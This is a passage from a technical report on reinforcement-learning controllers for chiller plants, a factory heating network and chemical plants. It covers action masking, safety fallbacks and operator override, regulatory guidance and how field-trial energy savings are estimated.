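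Most clearly, the program wastes computing on settings that have no effect. If it samples four temperatures for each of three chillers that aren't using their compressors, every distinct choice appears 4³ = 64 times among the candidates, so a list of 100,000 holds only about 1,600 different choices. Without those three settings, the program could try about 11 values instead of four for each of the other four continuous settings with the same amount of computing. Mechanical cooling wastes less because only the free cooling temperature is irrelevant, so each distinct choice appears four times.

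The networks should predict the same energy use for all 64 copies, but they receive the irrelevant temperatures as inputs, so their predictions may differ slightly. The program would then tend to pick the copy whose prediction error makes it look best. When it explores, it might prefer a candidate only because an irrelevant setting has an unusual value, and it would learn nothing about that setting from the trial.

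Irrelevant settings also make the training data harder to learn from. Suppose that raising a chiller's setpoint by 1°F saves 10 kW in mechanical cooling and nothing in free cooling, and that 20 percent of the records come from free cooling. A network that doesn't distinguish the modes would learn a saving of about 8 kW, which is wrong for both. The networks can distinguish the modes because their inputs include the number of chillers in each mode, but they need enough examples of both to learn the difference.

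Finally, BCOOLER samples new values near the previous ones, so a chiller's requested temperature could drift away from a sensible value during a long cold spell, when the compressors are off and the setting has no effect. If it had drifted to 51°F when the compressors restarted, and the largest allowed step were 4°F, the program would need two steps to get back to 44°F.

A simple fix would be to replace every irrelevant setting with a constant, both in the candidates and in the training records. This would remove the duplicates and prevent settings that have no effect from changing the networks' input.

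### Masking inside a policy network

A controller with a policy network can apply the mask before it chooses an action. When the list of actions is short, the network gives each one a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, using the formula from BCOOLER's exploration rule without the factor β.

To mask an invalid action, the program replaces its score with minus infinity or, in practice, a large negative number such as −100 million. The action's probability becomes zero, and the probabilities of the other actions rise so that they add up to 1.

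*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that all have a score of 1. The table uses the paper's numbers with invented labels from a cooling plant. Free cooling is invalid because the day is warm. The program randomly draws "one chiller" and receives a reward of 1. A policy gradient method then adjusts the scores to make that action more likely. With a reward of 1, the adjustment is 1 − P for the chosen action and −P for each of the others, where P is the probability of the action being adjusted.

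| | One chiller | Two chillers | Three chillers | Free cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adjustment without mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Adjustment with mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |

This trial gave the program no information about free cooling, so the mask keeps the score for free cooling the same, which the program would otherwise lower.

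The learning method remains valid when a mask is imposed from outside. The policy gradient theorem shows how to adjust a network's weights to raise its expected return, provided the action probabilities are differentiable, meaning that they change smoothly with the weights. Huang and Ontañón point out that, in any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is itself a valid policy, and the adjustments in the last row are its gradient.

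The program must therefore use the masked probabilities both to draw actions and to calculate adjustments. Huang and Ontañón also tested a version that used the mask only to draw actions, and its policy changed much more abruptly between updates. On the largest map of a simple strategy game, this version needed 49 percent of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18 percent for correct masking.

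The same experiments compared masking with the common alternative of penalizing invalid actions. The program had to pick a unit and send it to gather resources. A random pick was valid 12.5 percent of the time on the smallest map and 0.34 percent on the largest. Programs with masking reached a score of 40 on every map. Programs with penalties reached 40 only on the smallest map and with only one penalty size, and they averaged no more than 1 on the larger maps. The largest penalty gave the worst results, apparently because it discouraged the program from trying anything.

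### Actions that are rarely valid

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains why unmasked training can go wrong. All the scores depend on shared weights, so when the program learns that an action is useless in the states it has visited, it also lowers the action's score in states it hasn't reached, including those where the action is needed. In a dungeon game with 43 actions, the probability of going down a staircase when one was present fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames.

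The same thing could happen with free cooling. By the first cold day, a policy trained without a mask from spring to autumn might have learned almost never to choose it. BCOOLER has no policy network, so this mechanism doesn't apply to it directly.

Given enough training, the unmasked program nearly caught up with the masked one in the dungeon game, with a final score of 43.9 against 45.6. When the team removed the mask after training, the masked program's score fell to −0.9, because it had never needed to learn which actions were valid. The team then trained the network to predict validity as well. With these predictions in place of the true mask, the program scored 43.2.

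Huang and Ontañón found a smaller drop in performance when they removed the mask. Their programs still scored about 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the largest. The drop may have been smaller because their mask covered only two of the eight parts of each action, so the programs had to learn the rest of the rules themselves.

These results suggest that a masked controller on a plant depends heavily on an accurate mode signal. If a faulty signal indicates mechanical cooling while the plant is in free cooling, the mask removes the settings the controller needs.

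A plant's mask is usually easy to compute, because the control system knows the mode and which machines are available. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, study the harder case in which a program must discover the valid actions by trying them. They assume that a linear formula with d unknown coefficients determines whether an action is valid, and that each attempt reveals the formula's exact value for that action. A program then makes at most d mistakes if it never tries an action that it could infer is invalid from earlier attempts. They also study sets of invalid actions that change over time, as they would when a chiller goes out of service. The theory assumes noise-free feedback, and on a live plant even one invalid attempt might be unacceptable.

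### Masks for temperatures and flows

A softmax mask needs a list of actions, and *Bellman-Taylor Score Decoding for Markov Decision Processes with State-Dependent Feasible Action Sets* (2026) argues that the list can be far too long when each action combines many settings. Temperatures and flows are also continuous, so any list of their values is an approximation.

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, propose three masks for continuous actions. The ray mask shrinks the whole range of actions into the valid part. If c is the center of the valid range, it converts an action a into

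a′ = c + (d_valid / d_all)(a − c)

where d_valid and d_all are the distances from c to the edge of the valid range and of the whole range, in the direction of a. Suppose the tower water setpoint can lie between 40 and 100°F, but only 40 to 50°F is valid in free cooling. The center is 45°F. If the network outputs 80°F, the mask converts it to 45 + (5/55) × 35, or about 48.2°F. An output of 42°F stays at 42°F, because the two ranges have the same lower edge.

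The generator mask has the network choose a number between −1 and 1 for each direction in which the valid set extends, then converts the numbers to an action. Here there is one direction, so the action is 45 plus 5 times that number. The distributional mask cuts off the part of the policy's bell curve that lies outside the valid range. On a simulated walking robot with six settings, training with the distributional mask took about 170 times as long as training without a mask, compared with 2.7 times for the ray mask and 1.6 times for the generator mask.

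The team also tested leaving the policy unchanged and having the simulator replace any invalid action with a random valid one. On the walking robot, where a power limit ruled out more than 92 percent of possible actions, this method scored 235, compared with 1,942 for the ray mask. But on two simulated drone tasks, it did about as well as masking. Handling invalid actions outside the policy, as BCOOLER does, therefore doesn't always hurt performance much.

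These masks require a valid set without gaps or inward bends, and a plant with several operating modes may not have one. Suppose tower water may be at 42 to 48°F for free cooling or at 65 to 85°F for mechanical cooling, but not in between. In *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) derive formulas for sampling when there are such gaps. The program first picks a range, with a probability proportional to the share of the bell curve inside it, and then draws a value within that range. For a bell curve centered at 60°F with a standard deviation of 10°F, the shares are 7.9 and 30.2 percent, so the program would choose free cooling 21 percent of the time.

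The experiments cover only connected sets, so the method's value for operating modes is unproven. It also seems an awkward way to choose a mode, since the probability of free cooling depends on where the temperature curve happens to lie. Choosing the mode explicitly, then a temperature for that mode, would be easier to understand and check.

### The Darmstadt factory's two modes

At the ETA Research Factory, the factory's needs determine the heating network's operating mode, so the learned controller doesn't choose it. The network must supply water at 70°C in production mode and 55°C in building mode. The minimum temperature in the middle of the buffer tank also changes, from 45°C in production mode to 40°C in building mode, while the maximum stays at 85°C.

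The available actions are the same in both modes, so the designers made the mode one of the policy's inputs. The reward also penalizes temperatures below the current target. The policy can therefore learn to respond differently to a tank at 60°C in production mode than in building mode.

The network does have irrelevant settings like BCOOLER's. Each device has an on/off switch and a continuous setpoint, and the setpoint matters only when the device is on. According to Lademann and colleagues, the designers merged the switch and setpoint into a single choice with three options. A combined heat and power unit or the boiler can be off or run at one of two fixed setpoints, and the active storage tank can discharge, stay idle or charge. This rules out meaningless combinations such as "off, at 75°C".

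How designers express an action can also affect how easily a program learns to use it. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, found that in simulated cooling plants, a program learned to set a storage tank's charging rate, where zero means no intervention, much more readily than a target for the chiller's load.

The Darmstadt controller also has a true mask, applied before the policy chooses. Frequent starts wear out the combined heat and power units, so the mask enforces a minimum runtime of three hours, or 60 of the controller's 180-second steps. Once a unit starts, the mask presumably removes its "off" option for that time. This would leave 54 of the 81 combinations with one unit locked on, and 36 with both locked on. The policy also receives each unit's current runtime, so it can learn when the unit will be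 free to stop.

The mask makes long runs much easier to discover. Suppose an untrained policy picks each of a unit's three options with equal probability. Without a mask, a run lasts three steps, or nine minutes, on average. The chance that it lasts at least 60 steps, or three hours, is (2/3)⁵⁹, about 1 in 24 billion. The program would almost never complete a run that long, so it couldn't learn the benefits. A penalty for short runs would discourage the program from starting the unit without showing it what a long run achieves. This fits the results of Wong and colleagues, who found that penalties for frequent switching kept programs from learning anything useful on a simulated chiller plant.

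### One controller or one per mode?

Separate controllers would avoid irrelevant settings, since each would have only its own mode's actions and limits. Their main drawback is dividing the data. If free cooling made up a tenth of a month's 10,000 records, its controller would have only 1,000 examples to learn the effects of eight settings from. A shared network can also learn from the mechanical cooling records, for example how much power the pumps draw at a given flow. Data are less of a concern for a controller trained in a simulator, where separate policies mainly require more computing time.

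Having a separate controller for each mode also doesn't settle when to switch modes. A program could find the best action under each controller and compare the predicted energy use, but the comparison would be fair only if both predictions covered the same period and included the energy used in changing over.

Giving the controller the mode as an input is enough when the modes differ mainly in their targets, as at Darmstadt. When the modes allow different actions, as in BCOOLER's plants, the controller also needs a mask or a better way of representing actions. The input lets the network account for how the plant will respond, and the mask removes actions that are unavailable in the current mode.

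### Do masks exclude good actions?

Masking out free cooling on a hot day has no downside, because the plant can't do it then. The Darmstadt runtime mask, however, blocks actions that the equipment could carry out and that might sometimes be best. Lademann and colleagues acknowledge that building expert knowledge into the actions can speed up learning but may exclude the true optimum.

The mask also appears stricter than the manufacturer's requirement of a mean runtime of at least three hours. A one-hour run followed by a five-hour run would meet that requirement, but the mask forbids the one-hour run. If heat demand drops sharply an hour after a unit starts, the policy can't turn the unit off for another two hours. The policy can store the extra heat, but if the buffer tank gets too hot, the old rules take over.

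The mask may also have made the controller less likely to start a unit at all. Every start commits it to three hours of gas use, and a policy that gives little weight to later savings may avoid that. This could help explain why the second unit never ran, in addition to the reasons Lademann and colleagues give.

In simulation, runs averaged close to three hours, so the mask probably determined the length of many of them. Runs on the real network were much longer, so it probably mattered less often there.

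In return, the designers wanted stability, and the network ran stably in simulation and on the plant. It is unclear how much of that stability came from the mask, because the fixed setpoints and the constant use of the storage tank also steadied the system. The designers could test this in their simulator by training policies with minimum runtimes of one, two and three hours, or with a mask that enforces only the average, and comparing the costs and the number of starts.

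## What keeps the plant safe when the controller is wrong?

An action mask enforces only the rules that someone has written down. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to turn a facility manager's ability to spot violations into a complete list of rules that a program could check.

### Writing down the limits

Before the live tests, the team worked with Trane and the facility managers on a list that came to 59 limits on the settings and 24 on later readings. To keep the predictions simple, each limit on a later reading had to concern a single sensor that the controller's actions could affect. The bound could be a constant, such as 45°F, or a formula combining other readings with values that the manager had picked. One limit had this form:

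t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (o₁ − l₂)(h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂))))

Luo and colleagues explain only that t₁ is a temperature reading and that the other symbols are a mix of readings and values the manager chooses. The formula looks like a common cooling rule that uses colder water on hotter days. If so, o₁ is the outdoor temperature, and the target water temperature falls linearly from l₁ to h₁ as o₁ rises from l₂ to h₂, staying constant outside that range. The 3 would then be a tolerance in degrees, and h₃ a ceiling that applies in any weather.

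The values in the table are invented. The target is 48°F when it is 50°F outside and 42°F when it is 80°F outside, and the ceiling is 50°F.

| Outdoor temperature (°F) | Target (°F) | Target plus tolerance (°F) | Limit on the water (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 51 | 50 |
| 65 | 45 | 48 | 48 |
| 90 | 42 | 45 | 45 |

A manager might sum up this rule as "the water should be colder when it's hot out", but a program needs six numbers to apply it, and a mistake in any of them changes the limit.

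### Limits that are too tight, and limits that are missing

Limits that make sense individually can conflict. Suppose one rule requires two condenser pumps whenever two chillers run, another requires at least 900 gallons a minute through each pump, and a third caps total flow at 1,700 gallons a minute when the load is low. The plant could satisfy any two of these rules, but when two chillers run at low load, no action satisfies all three.

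The BCOOLER team found such conflicts when no candidates remained, and found other faults by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old rules. Several times, the old rules had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if a limit hadn't forbidden it. The team worked with Trane to relax those limits. Some limits on later readings were so tight that the old rules broke them too.

Engineers could probably catch many of these errors before a live test by checking old records against the list of limits. Every recorded action that the list forbids is either a past mistake or a sign that a limit is too tight. Missing limits are harder to find, because the old rules may never have led to the actions those limits should forbid. A learned controller is more likely to take such actions, because it searches for unusual combinations that save energy.

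### Layers of protection

BCOOLER first filtered candidate actions against the limits. The building management system then ran its own safety checks and could change the action BCOOLER requested.

If a reading still broke its limit by more than the tolerable amount, the plant automatically returned to the rule-based controller. It did the same if BCOOLER produced no action, which a software bug could also cause. The BCOOLER team and Trane could also each switch the program off whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable.

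The rule-based controller ran the plant by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but they had no effect until an operator flipped a switch. After a manual stop, Trane had to flip the switch again to restore AI control.

Operators were the safety layer best placed to catch violations of limits that nobody had written down, but they had to tell dangerous actions from unfamiliar ones. BCOOLER saved energy partly by running colder condenser water, so an operator who stopped every unfamiliar action would have lost some of the savings. Lademann and colleagues warn that operators may be reluctant to accept even a good controller if its behavior differs greatly from the rules they know.

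Layers also protect a plant much better if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the prediction filter and the automatic fallback each miss one dangerous action in 100. If their failures were independent, both would miss only one in 10,000. But if half of the filter's misses came from a faulty thermometer that also made the fallback fail, both would miss about one in 200. A limit entered in the wrong units could also make both layers fail together. An independent safety device with its own sensor would still work.

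Fallback is also limited because the old rules take over the plant in whatever state the learned controller left it. If the controller has just shut down a chiller that the building needs, the old rules may have to wait out the same two-hour restriction before restarting it.

### Who turns the controller back on?

At the Darmstadt factory, the learned controller resumes automatically after a fallback, as soon as the buffer tank's temperature returns to its permitted range.

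This arrangement lets an experiment run overnight unattended, but it also lets a bad policy repeat its mistake. If the policy lets the tank cool to 44.9°C in production mode, where the minimum is 45°C, the rules warm it to 45.1°C. Control then returns to the policy, which may let the tank cool below the minimum again within minutes. The designers could reduce the switching by requiring the tank to reach, say, 50°C before the policy resumes, but this would not improve the policy itself.

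Automatic return to the rules also makes the results harder to interpret. Lademann and colleagues didn't end a live run when the temperature left its range, so their figures for the learned controller include any time when the rules were controlling the plant. They don't report how much time that was.

BCOOLER's manual switch gave someone a reason to investigate before the program resumed. This was useful because some sensor faults came to light only after the plant had returned to the old rules. Until someone acted, the plant lost savings and training data, which seems acceptable in a building with apartments and a clinic but less so in a research factory. A designer could also combine manual and automatic resumption, for example by letting the controller resume by itself after one fallback but requiring a person's approval after three in a day.

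### The chemical plant at Yokkaichi

The longest-running case is a butadiene plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022 and then became part of ENEOS Materials. The plant uses a distillation column to separate butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points.

Operators had to keep the liquid level in the column steady while using as much waste heat as possible to reduce the need for steam. Rain or snow could upset the balance. The plant had tried PID control and advanced process control, which uses a predictive model to give PID controllers their setpoints, but neither worked. So operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored.

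Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of industrial control systems, developed an RL algorithm called FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming) with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. It tested the algorithm on a training rig of three water tanks in 2019 and on a simulated chemical plant in 2020, then proposed a trial on a real plant. Japan's industry ministry subsidized the project, which began in August 2020.

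The Yokkaichi program sets the two valves directly, without a PID controller in between, so the protection has to come from elsewhere.

Yokogawa (2022) describes how engineers built a simulator from the column's design information and trained the program in it to control the column. They then checked the program's decisions against past operating data to see whether control would have been stable and what the program would have done when problems occurred. They repeated the check with live data, and also looked at whether the product would meet its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the program's instructions. If the engineers found its behavior hard to explain or the energy benefit unclear, they went back to training.

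For the next six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the valve settings they accepted into the plant's control system. At one decision every 15 minutes, that would come to about 17,500 recommendations. Google's data center operators had found this kind of vetting too much work, but the operators at Yokkaichi were already setting the valves by hand, so reviewing recommendations added less to their workload.

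The program then took direct control. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials. Hand-written limits restricted the program's outputs, and the plant's alarms, emergency shutdown equipment and interlocks (which block an operation unless certain conditions hold) stayed active. The companies had planned how to respond if the program malfunctioned, and operators could stop it and return to normal control.

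From January 17 to February 21, 2022, the program controlled the column for 35 consecutive days, and the plant shipped the product. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Sakura says there was no manual takeover during the run. The lack of a takeover therefore reflects the staff's willingness to wait as well as the program's stability. The calls also suggest that some operators weren't sure they could use the override on their own authority, which would make it a weaker protection.

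After a maintenance shutdown, the program went back into use in April 2022 and ran for almost a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. In March 2023 the companies announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it, which Yokogawa (2023) calls a world first. At Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, Sakura said that it had been in use for more than four years, with regular shutdowns, without any problems related to the model.

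### How much of the Yokkaichi record can outsiders check?

These accounts all come from the two companies or from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. The most convincing evidence is how long ENEOS Materials has used the program. The company sells what the column produces, so it has good reason to return to manual control if the program causes trouble, and it could do so at any time.

The reported 40 percent cut in steam use is harder to interpret. Yokogawa says in a footnote that the cut is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. For example, if a column used 100 tons of steam a day and only 10 went to maintaining the level, a 40 percent cut would save 4 tons, or 4 percent of the total. The comparison is also with earlier manual operation, not with alternating days as in the BCOOLER tests, so changes in weather or raw materials could account for part of the difference.

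The companies' accounts of the 2022 shutdown also don't quite match. In 2023 they said one benefit was that the same control model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a routine shutdown. Yokogawa's later account describes a new, more stable version that began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both could be true if the old model still worked and the engineers replaced it anyway. But the year of stable operation that followed was with the new version, so it doesn't show how long the old one would have kept working.

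The plant's staff say the program keeps the column within 5 percentage points of its target level, and they hope to narrow this to about 2. They are working on a new model and plan to return to the current one if the new one fails. This is a second kind of fallback, to an earlier learned controller with a known record.

Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm at a larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In October 2025 it announced that several coordinated programs were controlling the removal of acid gases there. As at Yokkaichi, the engineers trained the programs in a simulator, evaluated their reliability, and connected them to a control system with its own safety functions. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial reductions of 10 to 15 percent in the use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5 percent in electricity. A detailed evaluation was still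 under way.

### Official guidance

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the US and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance for owners of critical infrastructure. Operational technology means the systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies' definition includes building management systems, so the advice is also relevant to a chiller plant.

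Much of the advice matches what the BCOOLER and Yokkaichi teams did. Owners should first ask whether an established method would meet their needs, as ENEOS Materials did when it chose its column. They should test an AI system away from the production plant, set thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system, and make sure the plant can fall back on traditional automation or manual operation. CISA also wants operators to keep their manual skills, because manual fallback depends on how well people can run the plant by hand.

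The agencies are more cautious about direct control. They advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. Read strictly, this advice would require a person to approve every action, which for BCOOLER means 288 approvals a day. But the agencies also suggest using safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors to decide when a person steps in. BCOOLER's fallback and manual switch come close to that.

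The agencies' advice on networks is harder to reconcile with remote control. CISA prefers designs that send data out of the plant without giving outside systems lasting access to it. That suits a program that predicts when a machine will need maintenance, but a remote controller has to send commands back in. Running the controller on a computer inside the plant would avoid much of the conflict, and the agencies suggest asking vendors whether their products can work that way.

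CISA acknowledges that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety certifications that industrial plants require. An owner therefore has few suitable standards for certifying a learned controller. Protecting the plant with separate, conventional safety equipment avoids part of this problem, because engineers already know how to certify that equipment.

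### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places binding requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment. One high-risk category covers safety components in critical infrastructure, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

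These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation adopted on July 8, postponed them. The amendment came into force on July 27, and the critical infrastructure rules now apply from December 2, 2027, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also gives the December date. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028. The amendment also takes AI in machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules and lets the European Commission set requirements under the Machinery Regulation. Lewis Silkin notes that the obligations for high-risk systems haven't changed and take considerable time to prepare for.

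The EU AI Act's critical infrastructure rules cover a learned controller only if it runs in a listed area and counts as a safety component. A public water plant is in a listed area, but a shopping center's cooling plant and a butadiene column are not. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, which draws on the Commission's interpretation, a system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them, even if nobody designed it as a safety device.

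A program that only saves energy or chemicals could therefore qualify. If a water plant's controller could make the water unsafe by choosing the wrong dose, its failure would endanger health. The owner might argue that an independent alarm would stop the water from reaching anyone, so a failure of the controller alone would be harmless. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, are meant to help settle such cases. Owners would gain more legally from building separate layers of protection if regulators accepted this argument.

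## How well have learned controllers done on live plants?

Every reported energy saving is an estimate, because no one can measure how much energy the plant would have used on the same day under a different controller. The quality of the estimate depends on what the engineers compare against. They can use an earlier month, a parallel production line, a simulation, or the same plant on other days, as the BCOOLER team did.

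### Two controllers taking turns

BCOOLER and the rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days, so they usually faced similar weather. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller also covered every day of the week once in two weeks. Each controller started its day with the water temperatures the other had left, so Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours of data after each handover.

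One controller could still have run during more of the easy hours, so the team grouped the hours by outside temperature and building load, compared the controllers only within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group.

| Conditions | Rules (kW) | Learned controller (kW) | Saving | Hours under rules | Hours under learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
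| Mild, low load | 300 | 255 | 15% | 40 | 60 |
| Hot, high load | 600 | 570 | 5% | 60 | 40 |

Here the rules average 480 kW over their hours and the learned controller averages 381 kW, an apparent saving of 21 percent. Much of that gap comes from the learned controller having run in milder weather. Each band covers half of the 200 hours, so averaging the two bands' percentage savings gives 10 percent. Averaging their savings in kilowatts gives 37.5 kW out of 450, or 8.3 percent. The team's description fits either calculation. BCOOLER saved a larger percentage in mild conditions, so averaging percentages would probably have given the higher figure.

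Comparing hours with equal load also keeps a controller from looking efficient just because it delivers less cooling. If a controller let the building warm up, it would remove less heat, and the analysis would compare it with the rules at that lower load.

### What the BCOOLER trial found

Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy than rule-based control at one site and 13 percent less at the other.

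The rules were a fairly strong baseline because engineers had retuned them while preparing the sites for AI control. Luo and colleagues expect BCOOLER to save more against the rules on an average plant. The 9 and 13 percent savings are on top of whatever the retuning achieved. The team didn't report that figure, which an owner would need to compare retuning with buying a learned controller.

BCOOLER kept readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did, though the published comparison covers only one of the two sites. Some violations occurred because the team had set limits too tight for either controller to meet. Luo and colleagues concluded from these results that occupants were as comfortable as before, but the results are weaker evidence of comfort than asking the occupants.

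BCOOLER saved more when the outside air was cool and the load was low, but it still beat the rules on hot days with a high load. Luo and colleagues suggest that equipment running near its maximum leaves the controller few choices. A plant that needs all its chillers and towers can't run one machine harder to ease the load on another.

Luo and colleagues plotted results over time for one site, where the cumulative saving grew during the trial. They offer several possible reasons but don't separate them: the networks had more data, engineers fixed software faults, and autumn weather left more room for improvement. Comparing early and late days with similar temperatures and loads would at least remove most of the weather's effect.

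The trial ran from summer into autumn, so it provides little evidence about winter. The trend toward larger savings in cool weather should not be extended to winter, because free cooling removes the trade-off between towers and chillers that BCOOLER exploited. Three months is also too short to show whether the savings would last through years of wear, cleaning and staff changes. The figures are for a program that changed during the trial, since the networks retrained daily and people adjusted the software and the limits.

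### How long does a trial have to be?

Luo and colleagues report each saving as a single figure. A rough calculation shows how much chance could matter. Suppose that, after correcting for weather and load, a plant's daily energy use still varies by 10 percent for reasons nobody recorded. If each controller runs for n days, and the days are independent, the standard error of the estimated saving is about

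10% × √(2/n)

If a plant's daily results vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and two controllers run for 45 days each, as in a three-month trial, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 2.1 percentage points. A saving of 9 percent would then be hard to explain by chance. With three days each, the length of the live runs at the Darmstadt factory, the standard error is 8.2 points, so a 4 percent difference in cost could easily be luck.

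The formula also explains why the BCOOLER team tested none of its remedies separately. Suppose one remedy, such as training only on BCOOLER's own records, improved the result by 2 percentage points. Measuring that improvement with a standard error of 1 point would take 200 days with the remedy and 200 days without it. The equipment would keep changing over that period of more than a year.

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, published margins of error for a much smaller system, the heat pump of an occupied house in Indiana. They compared a learned controller and a predictive controller with ordinary operation, in which the thermostat followed the occupants' preferred temperatures. After discarding days with missing data or mixed control, they had 23 days for each of the two controllers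 and 65 days of ordinary operation.

The baseline and the predictive controller took turns during the winter of 2022 to 2023, but the learned controller ran two years later, in January and February 2025. The team corrected for weather by fitting a straight line for each controller:

E ≈ β(x − x₀)

E is the heat pump's energy use in a day, x is the day's average outdoor temperature, and x₀ is the temperature at which the house needs no heating. All three lines share the same x₀, so the learned controller's percentage saving is the same at any outdoor temperature below x₀. It equals 1 − β_learned/β_baseline, where β is the slope of each line. As an invented example, if x₀ is 15°C, a baseline slope of −5 kWh per degree gives 75 kWh on a day that averages 0°C. A learned controller with a slope of −4 would use 60 kWh, a saving of 20 percent.

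The learned controller saved 20.9 percent (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3), and the predictive controller saved 18.1 percent (4.4 to 30.9). Both probably saved something, but the data aren't precise enough to tell which was better. The correction also adjusts only for the weather. If the occupants cooked more or left fewer doors open in 2025, the estimated savings would include the effect of those changes.

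Part of the saving came from keeping the house colder. On one cold day, the learned controller used 79.4 kWh, the predictive controller 85 and the baseline 92.9, but the learned controller kept the house one to two degrees below the preferred temperature. The occupants complained of discomfort three times during the learned controller's month. To separate efficiency from the effect of lower indoor temperatures, the team repeated the calculation using the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature instead of outdoor temperature alone. BCOOLER's load bands serve the same purpose.

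### Savings that move next door

A trial can also overestimate energy savings by measuring only part of a building. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) studies trials in which a new controller runs a few rooms and researchers report the energy saved in those rooms. If the controller lets one room cool down in winter, heat flows in from the rooms next door, which then need more heating.

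For one controlled zone, with energy prices that are the same everywhere and change slowly, they derive a simple expression for how much the reported saving exceeds the true one, relative to the true one:

overestimate = α₁₂ / α₁₀

α₁₂ measures how easily heat flows between the controlled zone and its neighbors, and α₁₀ measures how easily it flows between the zone and the outdoors. A zone in the middle of a building has no contact with the outdoors, so α₁₀ is zero and none of the reported saving is real.

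Khabbazi and Kircher simulated a building during five very cold days, with an advanced controller running a quarter of the floor area. Heating that quarter cost $8.34 instead of $10.17, a saving of 18 percent. Heating the rest cost $1.21 more, so the building as a whole saved only $0.62, or 1.5 percent. Counting only the controlled quarter therefore makes the saving look almost three times as large in dollars as it was.

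*Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews field trials in homes and commercial buildings and calls for better experimental protocols. Of the 80 papers it covers on commercial buildings, 34 describe control of a whole building. None of the other 46 explicitly accounts for heat from adjacent zones when calculating savings.

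BCOOLER controlled a whole chiller plant, so this error doesn't arise, but its objective counted only the plant's own energy. If BCOOLER supplied warmer water than the rules at the same load, the fans inside the buildings might have had to move more air to remove the same heat. If the reported savings also counted only the plant's energy, they would miss that extra fan power. The server-room trials in China left out the chillers, and Meta's figure left out the fans inside the servers.

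### The live record

The table lists trials in which a learned controller acted on real equipment and measured results were reported. It leaves out simulation-only results because they can differ from live results in direction as well as size, as they did at Darmstadt.

| Plant | What the program controlled | Duration | Compared with | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooling plants, 2021 | Chiller plant settings | 3 months each | Retuned rules on alternate days | 9% and 13% less energy | Luo and colleagues |
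| Two server rooms, China | Fans and water valves | Over 2,000 hours in 2024 | PID control in other periods | 14 to 21% less energy in the air-cooling units | Zhan and colleagues |
| Meta data center region | Airflow setpoint | About two years from 2021 | Old rules, design unpublished | 20% less supply fan energy, 4% less water | Meta |
| Darmstadt factory heating | Heat sources and storage tank | 3 days | Rules for 3 days | About 4% higher cost, colder water | Lademann and colleagues |
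| Yokkaichi distillation column | Two valves | 35 days in 2022, then routine use | Earlier manual operation | 40% less steam for level control | Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials |
| Fadhili gas plant | Acid gas removal | Not stated | Not stated | 10 to 15% less steam and amine, about 5% less electricity | Yokogawa |
| Drayton Valley water plant | Coagulant dose | 2025 | Not explained | 13% lower chemical cost | RLCore |
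| House in Indiana | Heat pump thermostat | 1 month in 2025 | Baseline days two years earlier | 20.9% less energy, colder house | Mulayim and colleagues |
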